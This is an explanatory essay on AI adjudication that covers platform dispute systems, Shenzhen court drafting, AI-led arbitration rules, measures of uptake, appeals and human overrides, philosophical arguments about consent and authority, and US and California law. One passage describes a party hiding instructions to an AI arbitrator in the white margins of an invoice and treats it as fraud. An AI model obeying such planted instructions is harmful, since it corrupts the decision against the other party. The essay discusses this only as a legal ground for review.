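# Opt-in AI adjudication: what happens when people agree to be bound by a machine's decision

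## Binding decisions, consent and what can be measured

In AI adjudication, software decides a dispute or drafts a decision that a person then works from. Adjudication means applying rules to facts to settle who is right, whereas in negotiation and mediation the parties look for terms they can both accept. Several institutions already use AI adjudication in real disputes. Payment companies and online marketplaces let software close some disputes, and judges in the Chinese city of Shenzhen issue judgments that a language model has helped write. Since late 2025, businesses in the United States have been able to agree to arbitration in which an AI system drafts the decision. Some people knowingly choose AI adjudication, many accept it through terms of service they have never read, and defendants in court have no choice.

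Much of this falls under online dispute resolution (ODR), in which disputes are handled over the internet and software does some or all of the negotiating, mediating or deciding. The term can confuse because it covers both settlements and decisions. Colin Rule, who ran dispute resolution at eBay and its then subsidiary PayPal, wrote in *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (2010) that 90% of eBay's disputes were "resolved entirely by software", while noting that most cases ended amicably. When two people reach a settlement through a web form, the software has carried their messages but has not adjudicated their dispute.

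### One dispute in three systems

Suppose a buyer pays $80 through PayPal for a lamp that arrives with a cracked shade, and the seller says it was intact when it left the shop. Under PayPal's refund terms (PayPal, 2026), the buyer first opens a dispute, and PayPal freezes the payment in the seller's account while the two try to agree. If they fail, the buyer, the seller or PayPal can turn the dispute into a claim. If nobody does so within 20 days, the dispute closes automatically and the buyer gets no refund, even though no one has examined the lamp. If the dispute does become a claim, PayPal may ask for receipts or an outside evaluation, and may require the buyer to ship the lamp back at the buyer's expense. It then makes a "final decision" in its sole discretion. PayPal does not promise that an employee will make that decision.

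This is a binding decision, meaning that it takes effect or can be enforced whether or not the loser accepts it. PayPal needs no court to enforce it because it already holds the money. The loser may be able to appeal, which means asking a higher or different decision-maker to review the decision. PayPal considers appeals based on new information or a claimed error in its decision-making, and a buyer who paid by card can still take the dispute to the card issuer. Sellers can have fewer options. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against financial firms in Britain, describes an eBay seller, Miss C, who lost a refund claim after being told her case was strong. eBay debited her balance, and she did not get the item back. She was first told that she could appeal, though not online, and then that she could not appeal at all.

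Suppose that the buyer sues in Shenzhen instead. According to Xinhua's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, the court's AI system helps with filing, document review, hearings and drafting. It identifies the issues in dispute, finds similar judgments and generates reasoning for a new one. Liu and Li's *How do judges use large language models?* (2025) found that in this court the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons to fit it, and the judge revises those reasons into the final judgment. The judge's signature is a human sign-off, meaning that a person reviews the machine's draft and issues it as his or her own decision. Under the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), AI may never decide in the judge's place, however far the technology advances. The Supreme People's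 Court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). The state enforces the judgment, and an appeal from an ordinary judgment goes to a higher court, which can review both the facts and the law.

The third route is arbitration, in which the parties agree to let a private adjudicator decide their dispute and the courts enforce the decision. Filing a claim under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) costs $2,500, which is too much for a dispute over a single lamp, but a hotel builder who bought 500 of them for $40,000 might file. The builder files online, and the supplier has ten business days to agree to the AI procedure. If the supplier agrees, both sides submit documents and comment on the software's summaries of their arguments. The software then drafts an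 award (the final decision), and a human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it before signing.

A supplier who loses has no ordinary appeal, but can ask a court to annul the award (to "set it aside" or, in American usage, "vacate" it). The grounds are limited and mostly procedural, such as that the arbitrator was biased or refused to hear one side. The supplier generally can't reargue whether the lamps were really cracked.

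### How much authority, and what kind of consent

These systems differ in how much authority the machine has. At the lowest level, software summarises the case and a person decides. At the next, it drafts a decision for a person to approve. At the third, it decides but the losing party can appeal to a person, and at the highest, its decision is final.

Providers' own descriptions are an uncertain guide to how to classify a system. Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, parties who choose its AI procedure consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. On its public page, *AI Arbitrator*, the association describes the software as mainly a tool for analysis and summary and stresses that only the human decides. "Drafts for human sign-off" is the fairer description, since the software proposes an outcome. Before the draft exists, the human arbitrator edits the list of key issues and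 comments on the software's analysis of them. But the arbitrator still receives a proposed result, whereas the Shenzhen judges whom Liu and Li describe had already reached one themselves.

eBay offers a clear case of software acting without sign-off. When a winning bidder does not pay, the seller reports the item and the buyer has seven days to respond. A seller who remains dissatisfied can give the buyer a "strike", and too many strikes in a short period suspend the buyer's account. Rule (2017), in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, explains that no human neutral takes part at any stage, and that an employee reviews the matter only if the buyer appeals a second time. There is less judging here than the volume of cases might suggest, because the software mostly carries out the seller's choice. Refund claims on eBay ran differently. According to Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel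 (2014), in *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process*, software sorted the complaint and helped the parties to talk, but customer-support staff decided the claims that remained.

The other scale concerns consent. People give post-dispute consent after a dispute has arisen, when both sides know what it is about. They give advance consent before then, in one of several ways. Two companies may negotiate a clause in a supply contract, or a customer may accept terms of service that a company drafted alone. A rule may also apply by default unless the customer opts out. *eBay User Agreement*, from the monitoring site ConductAtlas, reports that eBay users can opt out of eBay's general arbitration clause by sending written notice within 30 days. Finally, a person may be subject to the procedure without consenting at all. This order is rough, since a default that is easy to opt out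 of can leave people more freedom than terms of service with no easy opt-out.

Consent to an AI decision is also separate from consent to arbitration. Even if the hotel builder and the supplier named the American Arbitration Association in their contract years ago, the supplier can still refuse the AI procedure and have an ordinary arbitration. Consumer contracts may develop differently. Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, expects companies to introduce machine deciders through the arbitration clauses already in their consumer and employment contracts, where the companies keep the cost savings and the other side seldom bargains.

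| System | Machine's authority | How consent is given |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal dispute that nobody escalates | Decides by automatic closing; PayPal may consider an appeal | Terms of service |
| eBay refund claim (Del Duca and colleagues) | Below drafting: sorts the claim, and staff decide | Terms of service |
| eBay unpaid-item strike (Rule) | Decides, with human review from the second appeal | Terms of service |
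| Shenzhen court case | Drafts for human sign-off | Not at all, for the defendant |
| American Arbitration Association procedure | Drafts for human sign-off | After the dispute, by both sides |

The Shenzhen entry needs a qualification because the Supreme People's Court policy allows all "users" to decline judicial AI or stop using it. That term plainly covers judges, but the policy contains no procedure for a defendant to stop a judge from working with a machine's draft.

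Small disputes are a useful early test of machine authority because mistakes involve little money, the loser can often seek a remedy elsewhere, and the systems keep records. eBay's guarantee, for instance, covers only the purchase price, and Del Duca and colleagues point out that a buyer whose defective phone sets fire to the house can still sue for the burns and the damage. There are also many cases to study. Van Loo (2016) notes in *The Corporation as Courthouse* that few consumer disputes reach arbitration, while companies' internal processes handle hundreds of millions a year. With larger grants of authority, some mistakes, such as a wrongful year in prison, could not be reversed the way a company can repay $80. An AI system that ran a public agency would also rule on people who had never agreed to it and might have no other forum. And people may accept a machine's ruling on a small purchase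 only because too little is at stake to contest it.

### Uptake

The uptake rate is the share of eligible disputes in which the parties choose the AI procedure. With post-dispute consent, both sides must agree. If 60% of claimants and 15% of respondents are willing, and their choices are independent, the uptake rate is 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09, or 9%. That figure alone does not show which side is more reluctant, because 30% willingness on each side would give the same rate, as would 90% among claimants and 10% among respondents. The rate also depends on the denominator. If it includes only cases filed by willing claimants, the same behaviour gives an uptake rate of 15%.

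Treating the two parties' willingness as independent is a strong assumption. The share of all cases that qualify could range from none, if every willing respondent faced an unwilling claimant, to 15%, if every willing respondent faced a willing one.

Respondents also have reasons to refuse that have nothing to do with machines. A supplier who expects to pay $40,000 eventually, and can earn 8% a year on the money until then, gains about $1,600 by delaying six months. The claimant may also tire and settle for less. Rule met this problem at eBay, where a seller facing a complaint about an item's quality often did better by stonewalling than by agreeing. eBay therefore let either party move the case to the next stage without the other's consent. The American Arbitration Association lets the respondent veto the AI procedure, which makes consent more meaningful and probably reduces the number of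 cases.

Terms of service distort the uptake rate in the opposite direction. Nobody can use the service without accepting the procedure, so nearly every eligible dispute goes through it. A rate close to 100% therefore does not measure how willing people are to be bound by it.

### Appeals

The appeal rate is the share of decisions that a party contests before a higher or different decision-maker. It can be low even when losing parties don't accept the decisions, because a loser who thinks only of the money will appeal only if the chance of reversal, multiplied by the amount at stake, exceeds the cost of appealing. If $80 is at stake, the chance of reversal is 30%, and appealing takes $30 worth of time and effort, the appeal is worth 0.30 × $80 = $24, which is less than $30, so such a loser won't appeal.

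The error rate may still be 30%. Suppose that an appeal corrects every mistake and that losers cannot tell whether their own case was one. Of 1,000 losers, 300 have lost wrongly, yet the appeal rate is zero. If the stake rises to $200, an appeal is worth $60 on average and all 1,000 appeal, even though the software is no less accurate. Losers switch from not appealing to appealing at a stake of $100.

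Real losers usually know something about their own case. A buyer with a dated photograph of the cracked shade might put the chance of reversal at 90%, which makes the appeal worth $72, easily enough to justify the trouble. Where losers can judge their chances like this, they will appeal the more obvious errors and leave the doubtful ones. But they may misjudge their chances. Rule reports that eBay automatically grants every buyer's first appeal against an unpaid-item strike but does not tell buyers this, so some who were certain to win presumably never appealed. The successful first appeals also do not show that the strikes were mistaken, since eBay grants them whether or not the strike was correct.

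Fees strengthen the effect. In Rule's experience, it is hard to persuade people to pay $30 to resolve a $50 dispute and nearly impossible to persuade them to pay $50. Their reluctance makes financial sense, because a nonrefundable $30 fee is worth paying only if the chance of winning is above 60%, and a nonrefundable $50 fee is never worth paying.

A repeat player, usually a company that appears in many similar disputes and can learn how a forum works or choose one that suits it, weighs an appeal differently. If one successful appeal would change how a platform treats 50 later claims of $80 each, a 30% chance of success is worth $1,200, far more than the $30 cost of appealing. Appeals may therefore reflect companies' grievances far better than those of their customers. They are also a poor guide to procedural justice, which is how fair people think the process was, regardless of whether they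 won. To measure that, researchers have to ask the people involved, including the winners.

### Overrides

The override rate is the share of machine drafts whose outcome the human reviewer changes, not counting changes in wording alone. If reviewers never overturn a correct draft, this rate equals the drafts' error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch, so the rate alone is not enough to work out either factor. For example, if reviewers change the outcome in 20 of 1,000 drafts, the override rate is 2%. That could mean that 20 drafts were wrong and the reviewers caught them all (0.02 × 1.00), or that 200 were wrong and the reviewers caught one in ten and signed the other 180 (0.20 × 0.10). The rate is even harder to interpret if reviewers sometimes overturn correct drafts.

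Workload is only weak evidence of which case is more likely. Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, according to the South China Morning Post. That is about three per working day. Many of those cases may have been simple enough to read both quickly and carefully, so the figure alone is not proof that any judge was careless.

What an override rate shows also depends on whether the judge or the model decides first. If the judge decides first and the model only supplies reasons, the rate will be low because the draft starts from the judge's own conclusion. In the American Arbitration Association procedure, the arbitrator can change the outcome, which would be informative, but the parties never see the draft award and so cannot know whether the arbitrator departed from it. Only the association could publish the rate.

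Even with a published rate, an institution would need to check its reviewers. It could have a second arbitrator decide a sample of the same files without seeing the draft, or it could add drafts with known errors to the reviewers' queue. Those drafts would have to come from closed cases so that the experiment didn't put any party's real award at risk.

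## Arguments about what agreement can justify

None of these rates can settle whether the loser ought to accept the decision. Suppose the lamp supplier agrees to the AI procedure, loses, and owes the hotel builder $40,000. Some writers think the supplier should pay because it agreed to the procedure. Others would ask how well the machine decides, which would matter even if the supplier had not agreed. Critics of both positions argue that people outside the contract may need things from adjudication that the two companies cannot sign away.

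### Freedom of contract

The case for consent starts with what parties may already do with their own money. The supplier could pay the full $40,000 without argument, settle for $15,000, or toss a coin with the builder for the whole sum. If the two companies may do all this, it is hard to see why they may not let software decide, since it at least takes the contract into account. The software need not even decide well for this argument to hold, because a coin toss can't show who cracked the lamps, yet a loser who agreed to it has little reason to complain.

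Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, use this argument to forecast how automated judging will spread. Gandall and McLaren have a commercial interest in the subject, as chief executive and chief technology officer of Fortuna Arbitration, the company behind a service called Arbitrus.ai. The paper starts with Judge.ai, an imaginary legal system that Kieffaber (2025) proposed in an earlier article. In that system, people can ask the machine whether a statute allows an act before they do it, and its answer is the ruling it would give afterwards. If the public dislikes the answer, the legislature amends the statute.

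The three authors accept that no country is likely to rebuild its law this way. But they call a contract "a small country". It may bind only two parties, who agreed to it themselves and can try a machine decider, drop it or switch to a competitor's. Businesses already pay for arbitration and want it to be cheaper, so demand already exists. As more commerce and speech moves onto private platforms, the platforms' contracts and the machines that interpret them would govern more of daily life, and public courts would matter less. The authors call the result the "Arbitration State".

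Gandall and colleagues' scheme replaces appeals with amendments. A party that dislikes a ruling has to get the machine changed, which needs the other side's cooperation. They expect the winner to cooperate because the next unclear point may go against it, and today's loser could then refuse to help. That is plausible between a builder and a supplier who trade every month and win about equally often, but much less so between a company with a million customers and a customer who has one dispute in ten years, since that customer has nothing to withhold next time. And if the machine is deterministic, as they say it can be, an ambiguity that favours the company today will favour it in every later case of the same kind, so the company would lose money by fixing it.

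The authors concede much of this. They write that there "really isn't" an answer to the objection that big companies do not bargain with consumers, and they expect companies to use the chance to question the machine in advance more than customers will. They also disclaim any moral basis for the project. Their argument is therefore strongest for two businesses that are both free to refuse the deal. For a PayPal customer, it is mainly a prediction about what companies will do.

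*LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, a follow-up by Kieffaber and colleagues, calls "amendable consistency" a judge's highest aim. Consistency alone is a weak standard, because a program that always finds for the company is perfectly consistent. Amendability has to make up for that weakness, and whether it does depends again on whether both sides have the power to get an amendment.

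### Judging the output

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that a system is fit to judge if it reliably writes opinions that informed readers find sound, regardless of how it works internally. He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the American folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and perhaps ten people of average ability write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts, such as retired judges, evaluates the opinions without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human, since most litigants do not get the best judges.

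Lawyers often disagree about which answer is correct, so each panel member instead reports whether an opinion convinced him or her. The program would write the strongest opinion it could for each possible result and choose the result with the most persuasive one. If 70% of experts would accept its best opinion for the hotel builder and 55% would accept its best opinion for the supplier, it would rule for the builder. Volokh wants a different test for questions of fact, using recorded testimony from cases in which the testers already know the truth.

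Some critics think it matters how the machine reaches its decisions. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that even a program that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would be relying on correlations, for example between patterns of syntax in legal texts. Volokh responds to this type of objection by arguing that human judges often cannot say why they believed a witness either, and construct their explanations afterwards. He thinks a judge's oath and sense of responsibility are valuable as means to fair and sound results, so nothing important is missing if a machine gets those results without an oath.

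Persuasion has a more practical weakness. In the lamp example the two figures add up to more than 100%, so some experts would accept either opinion if they read it alone. A skilled enough writer might push the figures to 97% and 96%, and the difference would then be very weak evidence of who should win. It would help if the panel read the rival opinions side by side, but the supplier in a real case sees only the opinion against it, written by a system selected for being convincing.

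Passing the test also does not give a program power over anyone. Volokh wants special constitutional authorization before AI judges decide public cases, and he accepts that the public's refusal to see them as legitimate may be reason enough to reject them. He proposes trying them first in arbitration because contracting parties can consent to it. He also suggests that a consumer group and a business group could agree on test cases and acceptable results for each, and endorse an AI arbitrator only if it met them. This would partly address the bargaining problem, since a group with some power would have examined the machine on the customer's behalf.

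### Authority without agreement

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that good performance can itself be a source of authority. According to his "normal justification thesis", one person normally has authority over another if the second is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by accepting the first person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. One of Raz's examples is an arbitrator, who should decide based on the reasons that already bear on the dispute. The award then replaces those reasons, so the parties act on it and stop weighing the merits themselves. Raz later added the condition that, for the matter in question, getting the answer right must be more important than deciding for oneself. A $40,000 contract claim probably meets this condition, but a decision about whether to forgive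 an old friend's debt may not.

To have this kind of authority over the builder and the supplier, an AI arbitrator would have to judge what the contract promised, what state the lamps arrived in and what the law requires more accurately than each party does alone. If the supplier is right in 60 of 100 yes-or-no disputes, its customers are right in the other 40, and an AI that is right in 90 improves on both. But if the supplier keeps excellent records and is right in 95, it would make more mistakes by following the same AI than by relying on its own judgement. The AI then fails the test for the supplier, though it easily passes for the customers, who are right in only five.

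An AI system's authority can also differ by subject. People might have good reason to follow it on delivery dates but not on whether a witness is lying, so its average accuracy across all disputes would not be enough to establish its authority.

On this account, consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to have authority. A machine that meets the test has authority over the supplier even if the supplier signed nothing, and if a machine is right 30 times in 100, the supplier's signature does not make it more reliable. Agreement can still matter, because a promise to comply is itself a reason to comply. Agreement also makes the dispute easier to end, which is in both sides' interest.

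The philosopher Stephen Darwall has objected that being worth following is different from having a right to command. An accountant might manage the supplier's money far better than its owners do, and they might be foolish to ignore her, but she cannot order them to pay a bill. If Darwall is right, accuracy alone makes an AI arbitrator only an excellent adviser, and something else has to make its decisions binding. In a private dispute, the obvious candidate is the parties' agreement. The agreement would oblige the loser to comply with the award, and the machine's record of accuracy would give both sides a good reason to make the agreement.

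### Participation and the right to a human decision

Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, worries about what happens if good results become the main justification for authority. He adapts an argument about rule by experts from the political philosopher David Estlund, replacing the experts with algorithms. In the original argument, if better decisions justify power, the people who know best should hold it, and everyone else loses their say. Danaher thinks that neither resisting algorithmic systems nor accommodating them is likely to work without risking other things people value in collective decisions. People may end up with fewer opportunities to take part in those decisions.

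Danaher is concerned with public power. In an earlier talk on the same argument, he named new legislation, legal trials and regulatory policy as the processes at issue, because they produce coercive rules and judgments. The builder and the supplier are in a better position, since they chose the procedure and take part in it. But the worry returns if such agreements become widespread. Each contract may be voluntary, yet no party to one agrees to a society in which machines settle most commercial disputes, as Gandall and colleagues predict they will.

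Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that lost participation or anything else justifies a general right to have a person decide. He writes about governments using predictive software on individuals, in areas such as bail and welfare. One of the strongest cases for such a right that he considers is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. An employee looked into the result and found the mistake. Huq argues that one corrected mistake does not show that human review improves the whole system, because reviewers also introduce errors.

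Human sign-off on a machine's decisions is not automatically a safeguard. When the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, judges became free to depart from what was in effect a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Studies of probation officers found that their overrides made risk assessments less accurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 machine drafts are wrong. If reviewers correct 30 of those but also overturn 45 correct ones, the number of wrong decisions rises to 115. However, the evidence about probation officers may not apply to arbitrators who have read the file.

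Huq is also sceptical of the argument from dignity. A welfare applicant may find it more humiliating to have a powerful stranger air her failings than to receive a decision from a machine, and a criminal court can be as opaque as an algorithm to a defendant without legal training. His case is weaker on participation. He admits in a note that he may have no complete answer to the view that a state is legitimate only if people can take part personally in its legal processes, and says only that he does not find it compelling. Shany (2023) instead asks how new human rights have been justified in practice, and counts broad political support among the grounds. By that standard, people's attachment to human judges could count in favour of the proposed right even if philosophers cannot derive it.

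Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which at a minimum does not rest on flawed training data and meets common industry standards. He still excludes decisions with an ethical or other normative element, which covers much of what courts do. He based that limit on predictive tools that learn from past cases. Language models can now draft reasoned awards, so the technical part of his argument needs retesting. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the existing European right has "failed on all counts", but concludes that the law should give people other ways to shape and contest automated decisions before, during and after the decision-making process.

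### Someone who answers for the decision

The argument from accountability is that a binding decision exercises power over someone, and that whoever exercises power should have something at risk if they abuse it. Software cannot lose its post or its reputation in any sense that matters to it. A losing party may want both a correct result and a person who has to explain the decision, can be removed for deciding corruptly, and can correct a mistake.

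Gandall and colleagues reply that human arbitrators often answer to the wrong people. An arbitrator who always rules against a large company knows that the company may choose somebody else. Gandall and colleagues add that a rigged program, unlike a biased arbitrator, leaves evidence in its code. The first point is a valid criticism of arbitration, but the second is less convincing because the provider holds the code and the customer usually cannot inspect it. As Volokh acknowledges, a neural network's internal calculations may also mean nothing to a human reader. Even a complete record helps only if someone has a duty to act on it.

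Human sign-off is the usual way to make a person answerable for a machine's decision, but that person can sign with almost no review. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada under which software recommends whether to approve, deny or modify an unemployment claim, and a human referee signs the decision or revises it. The aim was to cut the time per decision from three hours to five minutes, which would leave the referee barely any time to consider it. If the referee disagrees with the software, the agency investigates the discrepancy, which may be sensible quality control but also makes it easier to agree.

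### Judgments and the public

The last objection concerns people who never appear in the case. In *Against Settlement*, Fiss (1984) attacked the enthusiasm for settling lawsuits, decades before anyone could buy AI arbitration. He feared that the poorer party settles because it needs money now, that lawyers or officials may agree on behalf of groups who never authorized them, and that a court has little basis for supervising a bargain it did not make. His deepest objection was that a judge's job is to interpret the public values in the constitution and statutes and make practice conform to them, and a private deal can bring peace without doing that job.

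This criticism applies only partly to AI arbitration, because the arbitrator does apply rules to facts. But the award is usually private and does not bind anyone else. Suppose a lamp has faulty wiring and 1,000 buyers each take the seller to a confidential AI arbitration. Even if each buyer correctly receives $80, the next buyer would still not know about the wiring. Public law could also remain unchanged, because no court would have ruled on whether the seller's standard disclaimer is lawful.

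*Three Things To Be Against* (2010) observes that supporters of settlement tend to equate it with agreement, so opposing it sounds to them like opposing autonomy. Issacharoff and Klonoff, in *The Public Value of Settlement*, reply to Fiss that settlement also serves the public. For small claims, the realistic alternative to a private decision is often no decision, since almost nobody will sue over an $80 lamp. Most such disputes also depend on facts that would not help clarify the law. Fiss objected to settlement as a general practice, and his argument allows that some individual cases are better settled. The equivalent worry about AI arbitration is that companies will send whole classes of dispute to it, including the few that raise a legal question many people need answered.

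### A test for the evidence

Under these arguments, consent has an important but limited role. A party's agreement justifies holding that party to a machine's decision only if five conditions are met, and each can be checked against what providers and companies do.

| Consent needs | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|
| Information | Before agreeing, the party knows whether software decides or drafts, and how accurate it is in similar disputes |
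| A real alternative | The party can afford a human decision, and refusing does not mean giving up the claim or an essential service |
| Freedom from pressure | Neither an urgent need for money nor the other side's power over a job or account forces the choice |
| A defined scope | The agreement specifies which disputes it covers and what happens if the provider replaces the model |
| A way to withdraw | The party can leave for a stated period, which ends before it knows the result |

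The final condition needs its deadline because, if a party could withdraw after seeing the award, every loser would do so and no award would be binding. The conditions are easier to meet when the parties consent after a dispute arises than when consent comes from terms of service accepted years earlier.

Even if an agreement meets all five, it binds only the people who made it. The builder and the supplier cannot decide between themselves what a guest may claim if a lamp injures her, or what the manufacturer owes. They also cannot make law for other buyers, even by publishing the award, because a precedent gets its force from a public authority.

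Agreement does not correct errors. If the parties to 1,000 disputes knowingly accept a system that is wrong in 5% of cases, about 50 awards will still go to the wrong party. Those losers may have no right to complain about the risk they took, but they have lost money they should have kept. The parties can agree to allow appeals, but then the appeal corrects the mistake, not the agreement, and only if someone has the competence and time to find it.

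The contract can also name a person to take responsibility for the award. Whether that person is actually accountable for it depends on facts that a signature can't establish: how long they spent on the file, whether disagreeing with the software had negative consequences for them, and whether anyone could remove them for signing without reading.

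## What the law allows parties to agree to

Suppose the hotel builder and the lamp supplier go further than the American Arbitration Association allows and agree that an AI system alone will decide any dispute, with no person reviewing the result. The system awards the builder $40,000 and the supplier refuses to pay. The builder now needs a court to enforce the award, and courts enforce private decisions only on terms that legislators have set. *The Robot Arbitrator Can’t Issue Confirmable Awards*, a post on the legal blog Letters Blogatory, argues against machine arbitrators on the ground that arbitration works as a system only because the state undertakes to enforce awards. On this argument, courts could stop machine arbitration by refusing to enforce its awards, without settling what judgment is or who counts as a person.

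### The Federal Arbitration Act

In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 sets the main terms. Section 2 makes a written agreement to arbitrate a commercial dispute enforceable unless there is a ground, such as fraud, that would invalidate any contract. Section 9 lets the winner ask a court to confirm the award as a court judgment. Section 10, which Justia's *9 U.S.C. § 10* (2024) reproduces, lists the grounds on which a court may vacate an award: someone procured it by corruption, fraud or undue means; the arbitrators were evidently partial or corrupt; they committed misconduct, such as refusing to hear material evidence; or they exceeded their powers.

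The parties cannot change this list of grounds. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that parties cannot add to it, so the builder and the supplier could not have a federal court check the AI's decision for legal errors even if both wanted it. In 2013, a federal appeals court held in a fee dispute between lawyers who had sued Wal-Mart that parties cannot waive the grounds either. Companies can therefore give up a second review of who was right, but not the right to challenge a decision made by a bribed or biased arbitrator.

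Whether parties can also give up a human arbitrator is disputed. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, raises the argument for enforcement in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). She points out that the Act's drafters were not thinking about robots, but they basically told courts to enforce agreements and awards according to their terms. If the terms name an AI, perhaps courts should enforce its decision too. Imre Szalai, another law professor, argues from the Act's history. Merchants' organisations campaigned for it because they wanted efficient decisions in commercial disputes, and he thinks its approach to what counts as arbitration is flexible enough to include AI.

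David Evans, a lawyer in Boston, disagrees. In the first part of *The Silicon Arbiter* (2026), he argues that parties may choose the terms of their arbitration but not what "arbitration" means. If they agree to settle a dispute by coin toss, he says, the loser may owe money under the contract, but no court would confirm the result as an arbitration award. He says the same of a machine's decision. Legal dictionaries from before 1925 define an arbitrator as a "person". Section 5 of the Federal Arbitration Act uses human pronouns for arbitrators, and section 7 lets them summon witnesses to "attend before them".

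His best precedent is *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019), in which the Supreme Court gave another phrase in the same Act the meaning it ordinarily had in 1925. He also relies on the "major questions" doctrine, which requires Congress to clearly authorize an agency to use powers of great economic or political importance. This argument is less convincing because a court that confirms a private award gives no agency any power. Even *New Prime* may not settle the matter, because a word with a fixed meaning can still cover new things, as when an email counts as a "writing" under a statute older than computers. Every arbitrator in 1925 was a person, so the dictionaries would have defined an arbitrator as a person whether or not being human was essential to the role.

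Evans finds stronger evidence in section 10. Software can't take a bribe or hide a friendship with the supplier, but it can invent a legal precedent or favour one type of party because of its training data. He calls this a "vacatur gap" because none of the section's grounds for vacating an award cover such errors.

The gap is probably narrower than he suggests. If the supplier hid instructions to the AI in the white margins of an invoice, a court could find that the supplier procured the award by fraud or undue means, because that ground also covers what a party does. If the AI ruled on a guest's injury claim that nobody had submitted, a court could compare the award with the agreement and find that the arbitrator exceeded its powers, without asking what the software understood. Partiality and misconduct are harder to apply to software. A program that favors suppliers has no relationship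 to disclose, and one that skips an attachment isn't "guilty" of anything in the ordinary sense. Courts mostly don't review human arbitrators' mistakes either, and David Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to vacate an award.

If Evans is right, the builder could still sue the supplier for breach of contract, because Evans accepts that parties can bind themselves by contract to follow a machine's decision. But in an ordinary lawsuit, the supplier could raise any defence that contract law allows. The builder would also lose arbitration's quick procedure for turning an award into a court judgment, which is much of what businesses want from arbitration.

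The second part of Evans's article (2026) adds constitutional arguments. One draws on *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk-scoring program in sentencing as long as they made the decision themselves. Evans thinks the same reasoning applies more strongly when the machine makes the final decision. The comparison is strained because Loomis was a criminal defendant who never agreed to the program, whereas the builder and the supplier chose theirs. *CFTC v. Schor* (1986) is more relevant to consent, since the U.S. Supreme Court allowed parties to have someone other than a federal judge decide their claim but held that their consent could not remove every constitutional limit. Evans argues that courts tolerate private adjudication partly because they retain some meaningful review, which section 10 might not give them over a machine's decision.

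### When a person signs

Schmitz and Evans disagree less about machine-only awards than their arguments suggest. Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that enforceability is questionable "if it's pure AI" and no human signs off on the award. So when she argues from the terms the parties agreed to, she is giving a reason to take such agreements seriously, not predicting that courts will enforce them.

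Both leave room for a machine to draft an award that a human then approves. Evans would require the arbitrator to exercise independent judgment over the substance of the award. To do that, the arbitrator needs access to the evidence, enough expertise to evaluate the software's analysis, authority to reject it and personal responsibility for the result. An arbitrator who only looks for obvious errors, has too little time or faces institutional pressure to agree does not meet his standard. He thinks the American Arbitration Association's procedure meets it.

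A judge would have trouble applying this test. Evans relies on the association's description of its procedure, and a losing party who never saw the AI's draft would have little evidence to dispute that description. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a losing party alleged that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the case, but the federal court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction.

Evans would allow machine-only awards if Congress authorised them in new legislation. He suggests that the statute require parties to agree specifically to an AI decider, so a standard-form arbitration clause would not be enough. The system would have to explain its decisions and be tested for bias. The statute would also name who is responsible for the system and give courts new grounds of review, including malfunction and systematic bias. Congress might reserve some disputes, such as employment discrimination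 claims, for human deciders. Only the requirement of specific agreement concerns the quality of consent, and the other proposals would apply even if both parties fully understood what they had signed.

### California and the limits on state law

Horton agrees with Evans that the federal Act covers only adjudication by a "person". Unlike Evans, he concludes that state law therefore governs machine arbitration, so each state can decide whether to permit it. He prefers this gradual approach to either a general ban or applying the federal Act in full.

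California has since passed a law, Senator Thomas Umberg's Senate Bill 574, that bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. Under the same new section 1282.1 of the Code of Civil Procedure, arbitrators must tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record and, as far as practical, let them comment. The state Senate passed the bill on 29 January 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), the Assembly passed an amended version by 75 votes to none on 31 August, and the governor signed it on 30 September. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Carolino (2026) reports in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*.

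The section makes no exception for parties who want the arbitrator to delegate. It is the clearest American example of lawmakers requiring human judgment even when the parties agree to do without it. The unanimous vote is weak evidence that lawmakers considered this point, because much of the bill concerns lawyers. The committees that examined it focused on lawyers who had filed invented quotations, which is a different problem from two businesses both wanting a machine to decide.

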